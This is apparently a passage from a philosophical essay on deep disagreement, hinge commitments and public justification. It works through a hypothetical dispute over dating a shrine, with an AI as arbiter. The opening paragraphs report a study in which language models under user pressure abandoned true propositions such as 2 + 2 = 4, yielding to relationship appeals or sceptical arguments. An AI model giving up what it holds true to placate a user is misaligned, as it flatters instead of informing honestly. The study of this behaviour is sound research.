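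All the October models abandoned the proposition, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough to make them do so. Some of the February models resisted those appeals, even when the user threatened to end the conversation, but later gave in to sceptical arguments about their knowledge and criticism of how they were arguing. Typically a model first conceded a general point about its training, then applied that concession to the proposition, and finally abandoned the proposition.

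Sokol and colleagues expected a model with core beliefs to keep a proposition even when it could not answer the argument against it. Pritchard's philosophy student does this when she loses the argument about her hands and picks up her cup anyway. The models that gave way instead treated even 2 + 2 = 4 as a claim they could keep only while they could answer the argument, which is evidence that these propositions were not working as hinges in those conversations.

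The researchers ran each test five times and recorded a failure if the model gave way in any run, so their results cannot show how often models give way. Some cases are also debatable, such as one in which a model called it "reasonable" to accept that the Moon landing was fake but did not claim that it was. The paper also describes the procedure inconsistently. In one passage, each run stopped when the model gave way, while in another, every conversation continued for all 20 turns.

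The researchers did not put people through the same conversations, so they cannot say that humans would do better. They also did not test whether the models would have given up trivial beliefs sooner, so they cannot say that models protect all their beliefs equally. A model may also have been playing along with the user. The researchers told models not to do this and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they did not look at the models' internal workings.

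Wittgenstein thought people show their hinges mainly in what they do. Researchers could therefore ask a model that has just declared the Earth flat to plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it chose a route that makes sense only on a globe, its declaration would look superficial. The models also rejected the false statement at the start of each new conversation, so they gave up their commitments, if at all, only within a single conversation.

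Some of the improvement between October and February may have come from training against flattery. Sokol and colleagues point out that this would not make the newer models' commitments less genuine, since many other beliefs could still depend on one that a developer instils late in training. They suggest testing whether a model also resists kinds of pressure that were not part of its training.

None of the five propositions is a norm of evidence, so the study does not show whether a model under similar pressure would stop relying on observation or start giving weight to revelation. Either change could alter the finding about the shrine without any new evidence about the wall.

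## Reasons that can reach someone with different fundamental standards

A deep disagreement rests on different fundamental epistemic principles or hinge commitments. Robert Fogelin, the American philosopher who introduced the term in 1985, concluded that argument cannot settle such disagreements. If he was right, the AI could explain radiocarbon dating perfectly and still give some members of the first community no reason to accept the date it produces.

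### What makes a disagreement deep

*The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005, reprint) starts with two people planning their errands. One wants to pick up the fish last. The other says they should go to the grocery last, because the ice cream will melt. These remarks count as reasons only because both people know the local roads and prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream, though neither says so. In a normal argument, people also agree on how to settle questions of fact. If two baseball fans disagree about how many triples a player hit, they look in the record book.

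Fogelin thinks that argument becomes impossible to the extent that people lack this shared background. In a deep disagreement, both people may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous, but the assumptions behind their reasons conflict. This differs from stubbornness, in which someone ignores a reason he would accept on another subject. In Fogelin's example of abortion, two people can agree about when a heartbeat begins, and even that human life is sacred, and still disagree about whether a fetus is a person. One of them may believe that a soul enters the embryo at conception. Stating that belief openly does not make it easier to debate, because it belongs to a whole tradition grounded in revelation.

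He did not think such disputes were common. Someone who considers it impious to conserve natural resources, because the second coming is near, might still be an expert on short-term leases. *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* distinguishes two readings of his pessimism. Epistemologists tend to take him to mean that framework principles by their nature rule out rational argument, while argumentation theorists take him to mean that the parties lack common ground. The second reading leaves more hope, since people can overlook common ground they have.

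Michael Lynch gave a more exact account in 2010. Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, quotes his four conditions, which amount to the following:

1. The parties share an epistemic goal, such as finding out what is true.
2. They accept principles that recommend different methods for the same subject, and those methods can produce incompatible beliefs.
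3. They share no further principle that would settle the matter.
4. Each can defend the disputed principle only with an epistemically circular argument.

By this definition, members of the first community may disagree with the AI in different ways even though they all give the same date. A member who would believe a dated inscription over the scripture shares a principle with the AI that could settle the dispute, so her disagreement is not deep. A member who ranks the scripture above every inscription may be in deep disagreement with the AI. The fourth condition also excludes many familiar cases. *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, also by Melchior, reports an objection from the philosopher Thirza Lagewaard that the standard examples involve only derived principles. Trust in radiocarbon dating is a derived principle because people can defend it without using radiocarbon dating.

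People can also have a deep disagreement without realizing that it is deep. In *Deep Disagreement, Epistemic Norms, and Epistemic Self-trust*, Barker (2023) imagines two colleagues who disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Connie automatically prefers explanations in which somebody intended what happened. Tessa has no such preference and follows the majority of scientists. Each applies her own norm competently, so neither would find a mistake by checking her reasoning.

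Richard Feldman has suggested that the parties to a deep disagreement could resolve it rationally by suspending judgement. But in Barker's example, the two norms apply to nearly every subject, so if Connie and Tessa suspended judgement about them, they would also have to give up most of the beliefs that rest on those norms.

### Whether the concept is worth keeping

Melchior thinks philosophers should abandon the term "deep disagreement". Fogelin invented it and could define it as he liked. Later philosophers have treated it like the everyday concept of knowledge, rejecting definitions that do not fit their intuitions about particular cases. Melchior replies that a technical term need not match anyone's intuitions. He also finds the term confusing, because "deep" can describe a dispute that is hard to resolve or one about a profound subject. He wants philosophers to study three kinds of disagreement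 separately: those about hinges, those about epistemic principles, and those that cannot be rationally resolved. The heritage board would lose little if philosophers dropped the term, since it needs to know which reasons could move the losing side, whatever the dispute is called.

Lavorerio (2021), in *The Fundamental Model of Deep Disagreements*, criticises Lynch, Boghossian, Pritchard and others for assuming that a dispute about one proposition stems from a deeper disagreement about principles, sources or hinges, and that both sides reason in the same pattern from different starting points. In Lynch's example, Abel says that the Earth is 7,000 years old and Cain cites the fossil record. Abel allows that such evidence can sometimes work, but says that the Holy Book overrides it. Lavorerio argues that if real disputes were like this, people would mainly debate whether the book is trustworthy,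 and someone like Abel would confidently dismiss all contrary evidence.

She compares this with a 2014 debate between Bill Nye, a science populariser, and Ken Ham, a creationist author. Nye mostly presented the evidence for evolution. Ham reinterpreted that evidence to fit the Bible rather than dismissing it. Lavorerio believes Ham would even accept Cain's principle that the best explanation of the fossils is the best guide to the distant past, and would deny only that it points to an old Earth.

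One public debate is limited evidence, because speakers choose arguments for their audience as well as for each other. When a questioner asked the debaters what would change their minds, Ham answered that nobody would ever convince him that the word of God was untrue. He may have held a principle like Abel's but seldom appealed to it. Still, Lavorerio gives the AI a good reason to ask a believer what she disputes before assuming that she rejects the authority of measurement, since she may think that the laboratory misread the charcoal.

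### Arguing from shared principles

A reason that can reach someone with different fundamental standards has to be dispute-independent, meaning that it does not assume that one side is right about the matter in dispute. Ranalli and Lagewaard (2025) illustrate why in *Desacordos profundos (Parte 2)*, the Portuguese translation of a 2022 survey. Marco believes that the Earth is about 10,000 years old. If he could use that belief to argue that Marie must have made a mistake somewhere, he could dismiss any evidence she offered, and she could do the same to him.

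The obvious source of such reasons is the principles that both sides already use. Boghossian and Pritchard both stress that there are many. The AI could avoid phrases like "science has established" and build its case from things a villager can see. She could count the rings of a tree her family planted and find that the count matches its age. She could then watch a technician measure the carbon-14 in wood from old trees whose rings others had counted, and see that older wood contains less. The same measurement on the charcoal would give an age of roughly 700 years. This argument still relies on observation and induction, which nobody can support without circularity, but it does not beg the question against her, because she relies on both every day.

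Appealing to widely shared principles has a limit that Lynch himself recognised. The blog gfreenotes (2012), in notes on an exchange between Lynch and the physicist Alan Sokal, lists two reasons why such principles may not be enough. A principle can be popular and false, and, more importantly here, some debates are about which principle has priority. Abel, for example, already agrees that fossils are evidence, but disagrees about what to believe when they conflict with scripture.

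A person can depend on a source without ranking it first, so the AI can't argue that Abel must rank his eyes above scripture just because he needs them to read it. A carpenter needs her eyes to read a ruler, but when a board looks longer than the ruler shows, she rightly believes the ruler. She can, however, explain why the ruler deserves priority by pointing out that her boards fitted when she trusted it and did not fit when she trusted her eye. The AI can ask a believer for a similar explanation of why scripture deserves priority about walls.

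Shared principles can therefore reach nearly everyone, including most devout believers, and can establish what the observable evidence supports. But they don't prove that this evidence should outweigh a revelation.

### Using a tradition's own tests

An argument can also start from principles that only the other side holds. Suppose the first community's biographical records show that the ninth transmitter of the shrine's date died eleven years before the tenth was born. By the scholars' own rule, the chain is broken. The AI could show this using only their records and their rule, without taking a position on whether revelation is a source of knowledge.

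*Incommensurability, Relativism, and the Epistemic Authority of Science (2014)* argues that dialectical arguments can give rational support without circularity, and so block a relativist threat to the authority of science. A dialectical argument, in the traditional sense, starts from what an opponent accepts. The broken chain is an argument of this kind. It might persuade a scholar more readily than any laboratory report, because she only has to apply a rule she already teaches.

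Pointing out a gap in the chain would remove some of the support for the wall being 1,200 years old without adding any for 700, and the scholars might have a second chain with no gap. The AI could also misinterpret the tradition's rules or miss an exception that the scholars know. The best model in the test of Islamic law described earlier was wrong about a third of the time.

They could also repair the inconsistency by deciding that a copyist got the tenth transmitter's birth date wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justifying Epistemic Norms* explains that requiring consistency settles little, because many different standards are consistent and people may even reasonably hold inconsistent beliefs. An author who has checked every sentence of her book three times can justifiably believe each one. She can also justifiably believe that at least one is false, since she knows that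 authors make mistakes. The entry also discusses reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general standards and their particular judgements until the two agree. Two groups that start from different standards may end with different results, each sound by that group's own standards.

The AI could judge whether a repair is honest by asking whether the scholars would accept the same correction in a chain that supported the second community. If they have always rejected such chains, they have a reason of their own to reject this one.

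The first community may use the same method against the AI. Its members can ask whether the laboratory followed its own rules about contamination without believing in radiocarbon dating. They might point out that archaeologists themselves warn against "old wood", timber that was already old when the builders burned it. The warning is sound, but it would not help them, because charcoal from old wood is older than the wall that contains it, and correcting for this would move the date further from the scripture's.

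### Records that both sides can check

People can judge an AI by its results without sharing its standards, as long as they can recognise a correct result. In forecasting contests such as the Metaculus Cup, contestants estimate the probability of various events, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. If an AI did well in such contests year after year, a religious believer could confirm its record without accepting anything the AI assumes about revelation.

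A prophet could enter the same contest, and the organisers would score her answers by the same rule. Some scriptures describe such contests. In the First Book of Kings, Elijah challenges the prophets of Baal to call down fire on an altar while the people watch. Scoring a forecast requires someone to observe what happened, but a believer who trusts her eyes has no objection to that.

Mathematics provides a stricter check. An AI model can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every step. If the proof passes, readers don't have to trust the model or know how it found the proof. They still have to trust the checking program, accept the logical rules it applies, and make sure the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean.

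Lean checks each proof separately, so it wouldn't matter if the model had been wrong about everything else. A forecasting record only supports an inference from past success to the next forecast. A finding about the shrine is like a forecast, because no program can check it line by line.

How far such a record supports an AI on questions that nobody can check depends on how alike the questions are. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy on checkable questions and *q* the probability that its skill carries over to another subject. If the skill does not carry over, suppose that the AI is right with probability *b*. Its chance of being right on the new subject is

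*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Suppose that *a* is 95 per cent and *b* is 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss between two dates. If *q* is 90 per cent, the AI has about a 90 per cent chance of being right. If *q* is 20 per cent, the chance is 59 per cent, and raising the AI's accuracy on the checkable questions to 99 per cent would add less than one percentage point. More success on checkable questions therefore helps very little when the doubt is whether the skill carries over.

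For a wall without an inscription, *q* should be high if the AI has correctly dated similar walls that have one. Success at forecasting elections is much weaker evidence that it can date mortar. Contest organisers also choose questions that events will clearly settle within a few months, and these are an unusual sample of the questions people care about. People can't estimate *q* from a track record on whether God revealed the date, because they have no similar questions with agreed answers. In the village forecasting experiment, most of the models similarly applied a forecaster's record to questions about fevers but hardly at all to questions about spirits.

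The same formula applies to scripture. If the AI's success with inscriptions counts in favor of its claims about unchecked walls, then the floods and battles that archaeologists have confirmed must count in scripture's favor. Appealing to a checkable record is therefore fair to both sides and gives a reason to anyone who accepts the check. It doesn't prove that the successful method is the only good one, or that it works where nobody can test it.

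### Choosing methods for an unknown society

Lynch thinks that when people cannot show one another that a method is reliable, they can still give practical reasons for adopting it. He adapts a question from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Lynch's "method game" is to ask which methods of forming beliefs such people would choose to privilege. *Choosing epistemic methods (2013)* quotes his definition of a privileged method as one that is worth teaching in schools, that people use to evaluate research, and that overrides other methods when they conflict.

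The players choose methods for an imaginary planet on which they will soon live. Whitcomb, in a review of Lynch's 2012 book *In Praise of Reason*, explains that they know the planet looks like Earth and that its people think much as people do here. They do not know which methods are reliable there. Machuca (2013), in another review of *In Praise of Reason*, adds that they do not know what social position they will have. Lynch argues that they would choose methods with five features:

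- **Natural:** people use the method automatically or easily.
- **Transparent:** others can readily double-check any one person's use of it.
- **Intersubjective:** whole groups tend to judge its results, at least in the long run.
- **Repeatable:** it gives like results in like cases.
- **Adaptable:** it works on a wide range of problems.

The players would choose natural methods because they could hardly avoid using them. They would want transparency because powerful people could exploit a method that nobody else could check. For example, if only a hereditary priesthood could say what a scripture implied about property, a player who turned out to be outside it could lose her land because of a ruling she could not check. Lynch thinks observation, deduction and induction have all five features and that consulting the Bible does not.

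Lynch applies the result to the real world by appealing to respect. He argues that people who regard one another as free and equal owe each other reasons that they can all assess from a common point of view. In an essay about the book, he warns that without common standards "politics becomes war by other means". Elsewhere he describes a liberal tradition that uses epistemic principles to justify political ones. The method game does the reverse, using political values to justify epistemic principles.

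The argument avoids epistemic circularity because it does not conclude that observation is reliable. Machuca thinks this is also its weakness, since the sceptic wanted a reason to think the methods reliable, not a reason to find them convenient. Lynch replies that committing to a principle means treating its method as reliable and no longer asking, for the time being, whether it is, so if the commitment is rational, the beliefs that the method produces are too. Machuca asks why the players would have to believe anything. They could accept the methods for practical purposes, as a defence lawyer can work on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. A member of the first community could likewise accept 700 years for the purposes of the ruling and still believe 1,200.

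Whitcomb objects that silly methods can have most of the five features Lynch favours. One such method is to believe every proposition, whatever the evidence. Anyone can check whether a person has followed this rule, and it applies to every problem. A defender of Lynch could answer that a method needs all five features and that nobody finds it natural to believe everything. That answer relies heavily on naturalness, and Whitcomb points out that disease is natural too.

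Naturalness would also count against radiocarbon dating, which nobody does automatically and few villagers could repeat. Lynch's defenders could reply that the observations and inferences behind the method justify it. An AI would be harder to defend, because people cannot follow its internal workings step by step and its answers may change with the wording of a question. The players might favour the AI's standard but still refuse to let an AI apply it unless it gave evidence they could check themselves.

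Believers may also want different things from a method. Whitcomb suggests that some religious players would choose to consult the Bible because they value respect for God. A player who thinks her salvation depends on living by scripture has even more reason to do so, since protection from a greedy priesthood matters little compared with eternal life. In Lynch's 2010 version, the players are not allowed to favour a method because of their upbringing, education or religion. A believer can then ask why she should accept a choice made by someone who has set their religion aside. In the later version, as Whitcomb describes it, the players keep their values, so a believer can choose scripture.

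Lynch has a partial reply to the second case. The players do not know which methods are reliable on the planet, so the believer does not know whether the scripture there comes from God. She might be honouring a forgery if she follows it. This reply would not persuade someone who is sure that God would give every world a true scripture.

Lynch's later paper *After the Spade Turns* (2016) suggests that the prospects for rational persuasion depend on whether people can make sense of objective practical reasons for their first principles. Such reasons presumably would not depend on what a particular person wants. Without them, the method game can persuade only people who care enough about being able to check how others use power over them.

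Other critics doubt that the game suits real politics. Lagewaard (2021), in *An agonistic response to deep disagreement*, argues that the game has no bearing on the actual world and that restricting which reasons count may exclude those of marginalised people. If the first community were a poor minority with only oral records, a rule in favour of laboratory evidence would disadvantage it from the start. Lagewaard prefers an "agonistic" approach, which values conflict and diversity and does not aim at consensus. That may be good advice for a parliament, but the board would still need to settle on a date.

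In *The Problem of Deep Disagreement*, the philosopher Klemens Kappel reviews several responses to deep disagreement, including Lynch's, and finds none satisfactory. He agrees with Lynch that the problem is partly practical, but he thinks it arises when people have to make decisions together, because they need shared factual beliefs to do so. In the shrine dispute, for example, both communities may accept the law that gives the site to its builders, but they cannot apply it together while they disagree about when the wall went up.

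### Established practices and answered objections

Alston's argument is also practical. He holds that it would be foolish to give up established practices because any replacement would have no better independent support. Lynch asks what a whole society should privilege, whereas Alston's argument gives the archaeologist a reason to keep her practice and the believer a reason to keep his, but gives neither a reason to move towards the other. It also does not prove that either practice is reliable, as Turri's criticism showed. In 2005 Alston conceded that his earlier position was defective. He now denied that there was any single property of being justified and proposed judging beliefs by several different merits.

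Another theory, which draws on the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, treats justification as a social practice of raising and answering objections. A person is justified in accepting a principle if she can answer all the objections that people have raised against it. She may trust perception by default, and a critic needs a positive reason to doubt it. If he points out that colours look wrong under a red lamp, she can reply that she trusts her eyes only in suitable light. She never has to use perception to prove that perception is reliable, so she avoids the track-record argument, although many of her answers will rely on things she has seen.

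Defenders of this theory apply it to a society that has always consulted crystal balls. If gazing is unreliable, its results will eventually conflict with what the gazers see with their own eyes. The gazers should then explain the conflict or stop gazing, however old the custom is. The AI could likewise ask the first community to explain how charcoal from a 700-year-old tree got into the original mortar. If the scholars said that masons had repaired the wall, excavators could look for signs of a repair. If the scholars said instead that God's word outranks any measurement, the two sides would disagree about whether that answered the question.

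The theory's defenders would say that anyone who can debate with others already shares a practice of giving reasons. The scholars plausibly do share a demand for reasons, since they regularly ask one another to explain conflicts between reports. It is less plausible that taking part in debate commits everyone to the same view of what a good explanation is. A bad principle can also survive because nobody has yet raised the right objection. European physicians bled their patients for centuries, and had replies to the doubters of their day, before anyone systematically counted how many recovered.

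Under this theory, an AI would not justify its standard to the first community if it responded to their challenges by repeating a claim without supporting it, even if its date was correct. Models often did this when researchers challenged their answers in the study described earlier. The AI could answer questions about contamination, tree rings and repairs. But the community also objects that the AI gives revelation no weight, and the AI has only part of an answer to that until someone compares revealed dates with dated inscriptions.

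## When an arbiter is legitimate although its standards are disputed

The heritage board cannot put off its ruling until researchers have compared revealed dates with inscriptions. If it adopts the laboratory's date now, some members of the first community will lose the shrine because of a standard nobody has justified to them. They might still have to accept the ruling, as people accept a court verdict they think is wrong, but only if the board had the right to make it.

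### Why knowing best does not put anyone in charge

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out an influential argument for rule by experts. The argument is that political questions have true answers, a small group knows them, and those who know them should rule, so the small group should rule. Someone could similarly argue that the shrine has a true date, the AI is most likely to find it, and the AI should therefore decide who holds the site.

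In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about surgery than her patient does, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its right to rule them needs some other basis.

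Estlund points out that if knowledge gave a right to rule, believers in the true religion, whichever it is, should rule everyone who doubts it. An empiricist who says the AI should decide because it is right would have to grant that, if the scripture is God's word, its scholars should decide any dispute it covers, which few empiricists would accept.

Estlund requires a justification for power to be acceptable to every qualified point of view. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule others, but a view can be qualified and still be false. So even if the pope had direct access to God's will, that alone would not justify a state in coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

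Estlund applies this to the idea of giving economists or college graduates more votes in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He argues that doubts about their judgement can block the idea even if the doubts are wrong, as long as a reasonable citizen could have them. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability was close to a circular defence of democracy.

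Caplan's first point has some force in the shrine case, since nobody would date a wall by majority vote. But Estlund does give accuracy a role, which he explains with the example of a jury. A jailer who thinks a convict is innocent must not release him, because a fair trial binds the jailer even when the verdict is wrong. A coin toss would not bind him in the same way, so the verdict is binding partly because trials tend to reach the truth. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people for a similar reason, because the procedure that produces them is better than chance and is the most accurate of those that are generally acceptable.

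Suppose an AI working alone would date 95 per cent of disputed buildings correctly, while a panel that used the same AI and also heard both communities' scholars would date 90 per cent correctly. If the panel were acceptable to every qualified point of view but the AI alone were not, the panel would be preferable under Estlund's theory, even though it would make five more mistakes in every hundred cases. The losing side would have to comply with the result, but its members could still believe their own date.

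Estlund divides the right to make rulings into legitimacy and authority. An order is legitimate if the process behind it makes it permissible to issue and enforce, and it has authority if people have a duty to obey it. If the board's order were legitimate but lacked authority, the police would be permitted to remove the first community from the shrine, but its members would have no duty to leave when the board told them to.

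The dispute about evidence recurs in Estlund's theory because he wants the public to be able to recognise that the procedure tends to be accurate. A believer who ranks scripture above every inscription would grade the AI's answers differently, and might conclude that it does worse than a coin toss on questions about sacred buildings. Her objection counts only if her point of view is qualified, and Estlund leaves open which views are disqualified.

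### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave knowledge a more direct role. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one person normally has authority over another if following his directives would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than relying on her own judgement would. His directive then replaces her weighing of those reasons. Raz's model was an arbitrator, who decides on the basis of the reasons the parties already have. Zagzebski adapts this idea to defend believing what an authority believes.

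Both communities accept the law that gives the shrine to its builders, so each has a reason to hand it over if the other community built it. Suppose a member of the first community would identify the builders correctly in 60 of 100 such cases by following her scholars, and in 90 by following the AI. On Raz's account, this difference is a strong argument for the AI's authority over her, even if she rejects its standard. His view resembles externalism because it allows authority to depend on facts that the person subject to that authority cannot recognise.

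That seems right in some cases. A sailor who wrongly distrusts a good pilot still has reason to follow the pilot's directions. But if the scripture is God's word, the scholars may have authority over the second community in the same way. Raz could accept this, since he was explaining what authority depends on, not how to prove that someone has it. The board needs more than that explanation, because it has to act while the parties still disagree about who is reliable.

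Raz later added that an authority is not legitimate on matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing a religion is plausibly such a matter, but dating the shrine is not, because the first community would also be deciding what happens to the second.

### What public justification requires

Many political philosophers think the losing side deserves reasons it could accept. Public justification is the requirement that the use of power be supported by reasons acceptable to all reasonable people subject to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives a more exact principle, which amounts to this:

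A coercive law is justified for a public if and only if every member of that public has a sufficient reason to endorse it, though the reason may differ from one member to another.

A reason is sufficient for someone if she has some grounds for it and nothing defeats it. She can have such a reason even if nobody has presented it to her. On some versions, people may also have different reasons for endorsing the same thing. When one person trades apples for another's bananas, each has a different reason to trade. Similarly, a member of the second community might endorse the board because it is accurate, and a member of the first because her scripture tells her to respect honest judges.

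Most theorists count the reasons a person would have if she were better informed and reasoned better, since otherwise anyone could block a law through stubbornness or confusion. They disagree about how much to change the person they imagine. A theorist could fairly imagine that a believer had learned how radiocarbon dating works, but imagining her without her trust in scripture would remove the disagreement instead of answering it. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objects that it is patronising to coerce real people because of what improved versions of them would accept.

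John Rawls applied public justification to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, while Jonathan Quong also applies it to ordinary laws. On Rawls's version, the board might argue that it owes the communities public reasons for its basic powers but not for a particular date.

Bellolio (2025) argues in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification* that this is not enough, and that liberals must also justify the factual claims behind coercive rules. Harry Brighouse took the opposite view in 1998, arguing that people can revise their empirical beliefs without revising their identities. Bellolio replies that some religious identities depend on facts. St Paul wrote that Christian faith is vain if Christ was not raised, which is a claim about a historical event. The shrine's age is probably less central to the first community's faith, but the date alone decides which community loses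 the site. It would be odd to require the board to justify the law, which both sides accept, but not the finding they disagree about.

### Three tests for a public reason

Rawls allowed citizens to rely on common sense and on "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial" (quoted in Badano and Bonotti 2020, *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*). His rule does not settle the shrine case, because radiocarbon dating may be uncontroversial among scientists, but its result for this wall is highly controversial in the valley.

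The encyclopedia describes three tests, each of which tells the board something different about which reasons it may use:

- **Shareability:** a reason counts only if members of the public regard it as justified for every one of them, by common standards.
- **Accessibility:** a reason counts if members of the public regard it as justified for the person who offers it, by common standards. They need not adopt it themselves.
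- **Intelligibility:** a reason counts if members of the public regard it as justified for the person who offers it, by that person's own standards.

The table shows how the tests apply to three reasons the board might hear, assuming both communities accept measurement and ordinary historical criticism as standards.

| Reason | Shareable | Accessible | Intelligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charcoal is about 700 years old | Only if believers, once better informed, would accept it as their own reason | Yes | Yes |
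| An unbroken chain of transmitters gives 1,200 years | Only if the second community would accept it as its own reason | Yes, if the scholars have made no gross error | Yes |
| God revealed a date of 1,200 years | No | No, because the second community does not accept the standard behind it | Yes, if the believer has followed her own norms properly |

Shareability could leave the board with no admissible evidence for any date. Badano and Bonotti consider it too strict even for science, because competent scientists regularly disagree about how to weigh evidence even when they share all their standards.

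If reasons must be accessible, the board cannot consider the scripture's divine origin, but it can consider the chain of transmitters, which the second community can examine as testimony. It can also consider the argument that the charcoal came from a later repair. The board would then have two accessible reasons pointing to different dates, and would still have to decide which was stronger.

The intelligibility test is the most favorable to the first community, because its members could cite revelation itself as a reason. But the test also allows reasons against a ruling. The first community could reject a ruling based on charcoal, and the second could reject one based on scripture, so both rulings might fail. Critics object that nearly every law could fail this way.

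The philosopher Gerald Gaus replied that most people prefer an imperfect rule to no rule. Suppose each community would most like a ruling based on its own evidence, but would rather have one based on the other's evidence than an endless quarrel. Each would then have a reason to accept either ruling. But a community that already holds the shrine may be content to let the quarrel continue, and Gaus's reply would then give it no reason to accept a ruling against it.

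### Whether science is a public reason

The accessibility of scientific standards helps the AI only if people share those standards. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016), in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, argue that Rawls neither explained when science counts as uncontroversial nor justified giving it a special place. They also think citizens must be able to accept the facts behind their basic political arrangements, so these facts should not be too complex or speculative. Radiocarbon dates may be too complex in this sense, since few villagers could check a laboratory's work.

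Badano and Bonotti reply that a reason can be public if people of normal ability could have learned to follow it, even if they studied something else. Even without the talent to become a physicist, a teacher in the valley could have studied enough physics to see whether the technician had made a gross error.

They take the common standards of science from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (whether a theory leads to new findings). Scientists can agree on this list and still disagree about which theory best meets these standards.

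Badano and Bonotti add that people must agree about where a standard applies. They use this condition to exclude arguments for God's existence. Many agnostics accept careful reasoning about concepts in mathematics but deny that it can establish anything about the supernatural. Hardly anyone, however, denies that scientific methods apply to the natural world. A creationist may grant that the evidence for evolution has some force but still reject the theory because she gives her faith more weight. Badano and Bonotti conclude that scientific reasons are accessible to her, whereas arguments for God's existence are not accessible to the agnostic.

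This describes many members of the first community, who let scripture outweigh the charcoal but agree that the charcoal is evidence. It does not describe a member who thinks that measurement cannot bear at all on a date God has revealed. She accepts the laboratory's standard, but only for ordinary walls. The laboratory's date does not seem accessible to her under Badano and Bonotti's own condition. They could answer that almost nobody holds her view, but if power must be justified to every reasonable person, its rarity is not enough to exclude her. The board would need another reason to call her unreasonable.

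Klemens Kappel later defended a less conciliatory position in *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021). He holds, roughly, that a factual claim relevant to policy is part of public reason if and only if the experts in the relevant well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. He calls his defence dogmatism. He thinks the view has good philosophical grounds, but concedes that some rational and well-informed people may be unable to accept it.

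If the experts agreed about the charcoal, the board could therefore rely on it despite any member's objection. Kappel acknowledges the drawback more openly than Rawls did, but the board would still be telling some believers that it has good reasons for its standard and that those reasons may not be reasons for them. That is hard to distinguish from the kind of claim public justification was supposed to rule out.

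### Whether the requirement is fair to believers

Wolterstorff and others object that public justification treats religious citizens unfairly. An archaeologist can bring her whole case to the board, but a scholar of the scripture has to leave out what he considers his best evidence and argue from the chain of transmitters, which he may think matters much less. Critics add that this requirement can divide a believer's identity, because it asks her to set aside her deepest convictions when the stakes are highest.

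Rawls replied that citizens may give religious reasons in public debate as long as they add public ones in due course. The rule also restricts secular people. The board could not rule against the first community on the ground that there is no God, since that claim is no more accessible than revelation. It would only need to say that the charcoal is about 700 years old. These replies reduce the unfairness but don't remove it, because the archaeologist never wanted to mention God.

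Equal rules can also suit some groups better than others. In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, a symposium on Ryan Muldoon's book of that name, Scott gives the example of traditional Lakota believers, who hold Devils Tower in Wyoming sacred. They care more about having the site to themselves during rituals than about a right to preach in public, and would give up other goods to keep climbers away at those times. Scott says that American law on religious freedom generally protects preaching better than rituals on sacred land, and has no way to recognise such a trade. The first community could likewise complain that an equal right to submit laboratory evidence to the board suits other groups better.

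The intelligibility test would let believers avoid the exclusion altogether, but it would also let the second community use its own convictions to block rulings that favour believers. Whether that is a good exchange depends on which community is more likely to need the board's help.

### Whether an arbiter can set truth aside

Rawls wanted political principles to be reasonable but thought political philosophy need not call them true. According to *Incoherent but Reasonable* (2020), he avoided claims of truth to keep the range of reasonable disagreement broad. Raz objected that nobody can recommend a theory of justice without implying that it is true, or at least correct. According to Althorpe, Thomas Nagel argued that claims need to meet a higher standard in public justification than in private belief, and Raz and Brian Barry replied that it is incoherent to separate truth from belief, because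 someone who believes a thing already takes it to be true.

The objection would be serious if the board called 700 years an acceptable date without taking a view on whether it was correct, because the legal question is who actually built the shrine. But Rawls may not have meant his restraint to cover findings of fact. Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, thinks Rawls may have required factual claims to be both true and acceptable. On that reading, the AI should report the date it thinks correct, and the board should check that the reasons for that date are public.

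The board can still decline to say whether the scripture is revealed. In *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, Edenberg (2025) separates three questions: what a person should believe when others disagree, how to treat those who disagree, and how a political community should manage the disagreement. She thinks Rawls was right to answer the third without answering the first. Similarly, a judge may exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally even if she believes it, because she holds that the court must not convict on it.

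David Enoch doubts that citizens can combine these attitudes so easily. According to Edenberg, he argues that anything that persuaded a believer to keep her religion out of politics would also weaken her reasons for believing it, and that if she stays fully convinced, she has no epistemic reason to keep it out. This argument does not rule out a moral reason. A member of the first community could be certain of the scripture's date and still think it wrong to take a shrine from people on grounds they have no reason to accept.

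### Circularity at the political level

The demand for public justification is itself controversial. *Self-defeat and the foundations of public reason* (Bajaj 2017) describes an objection that Raz, Steven Wall, Allen Buchanan and Enoch have all made. The principle that power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable citizens seems to fail its own test if some reasonable citizens reject it.

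Estlund shows how hard this is to avoid. Suppose the principle is that a claim may be used in political justification only if all redheads accept it. Most redheads would surely reject this principle, so it would exclude itself. To pass its own test, a principle of this form has to name a group whose members all agree that claims need their group's acceptance. Philosophers can achieve that by counting people as reasonable only if they accept public justification. Rawls comes close to this when he describes reasonable citizens as willing, among other things, to rely on methods of reasoning that others can share or access. A believer who insists on settling the date by revelation would lack that willingness.

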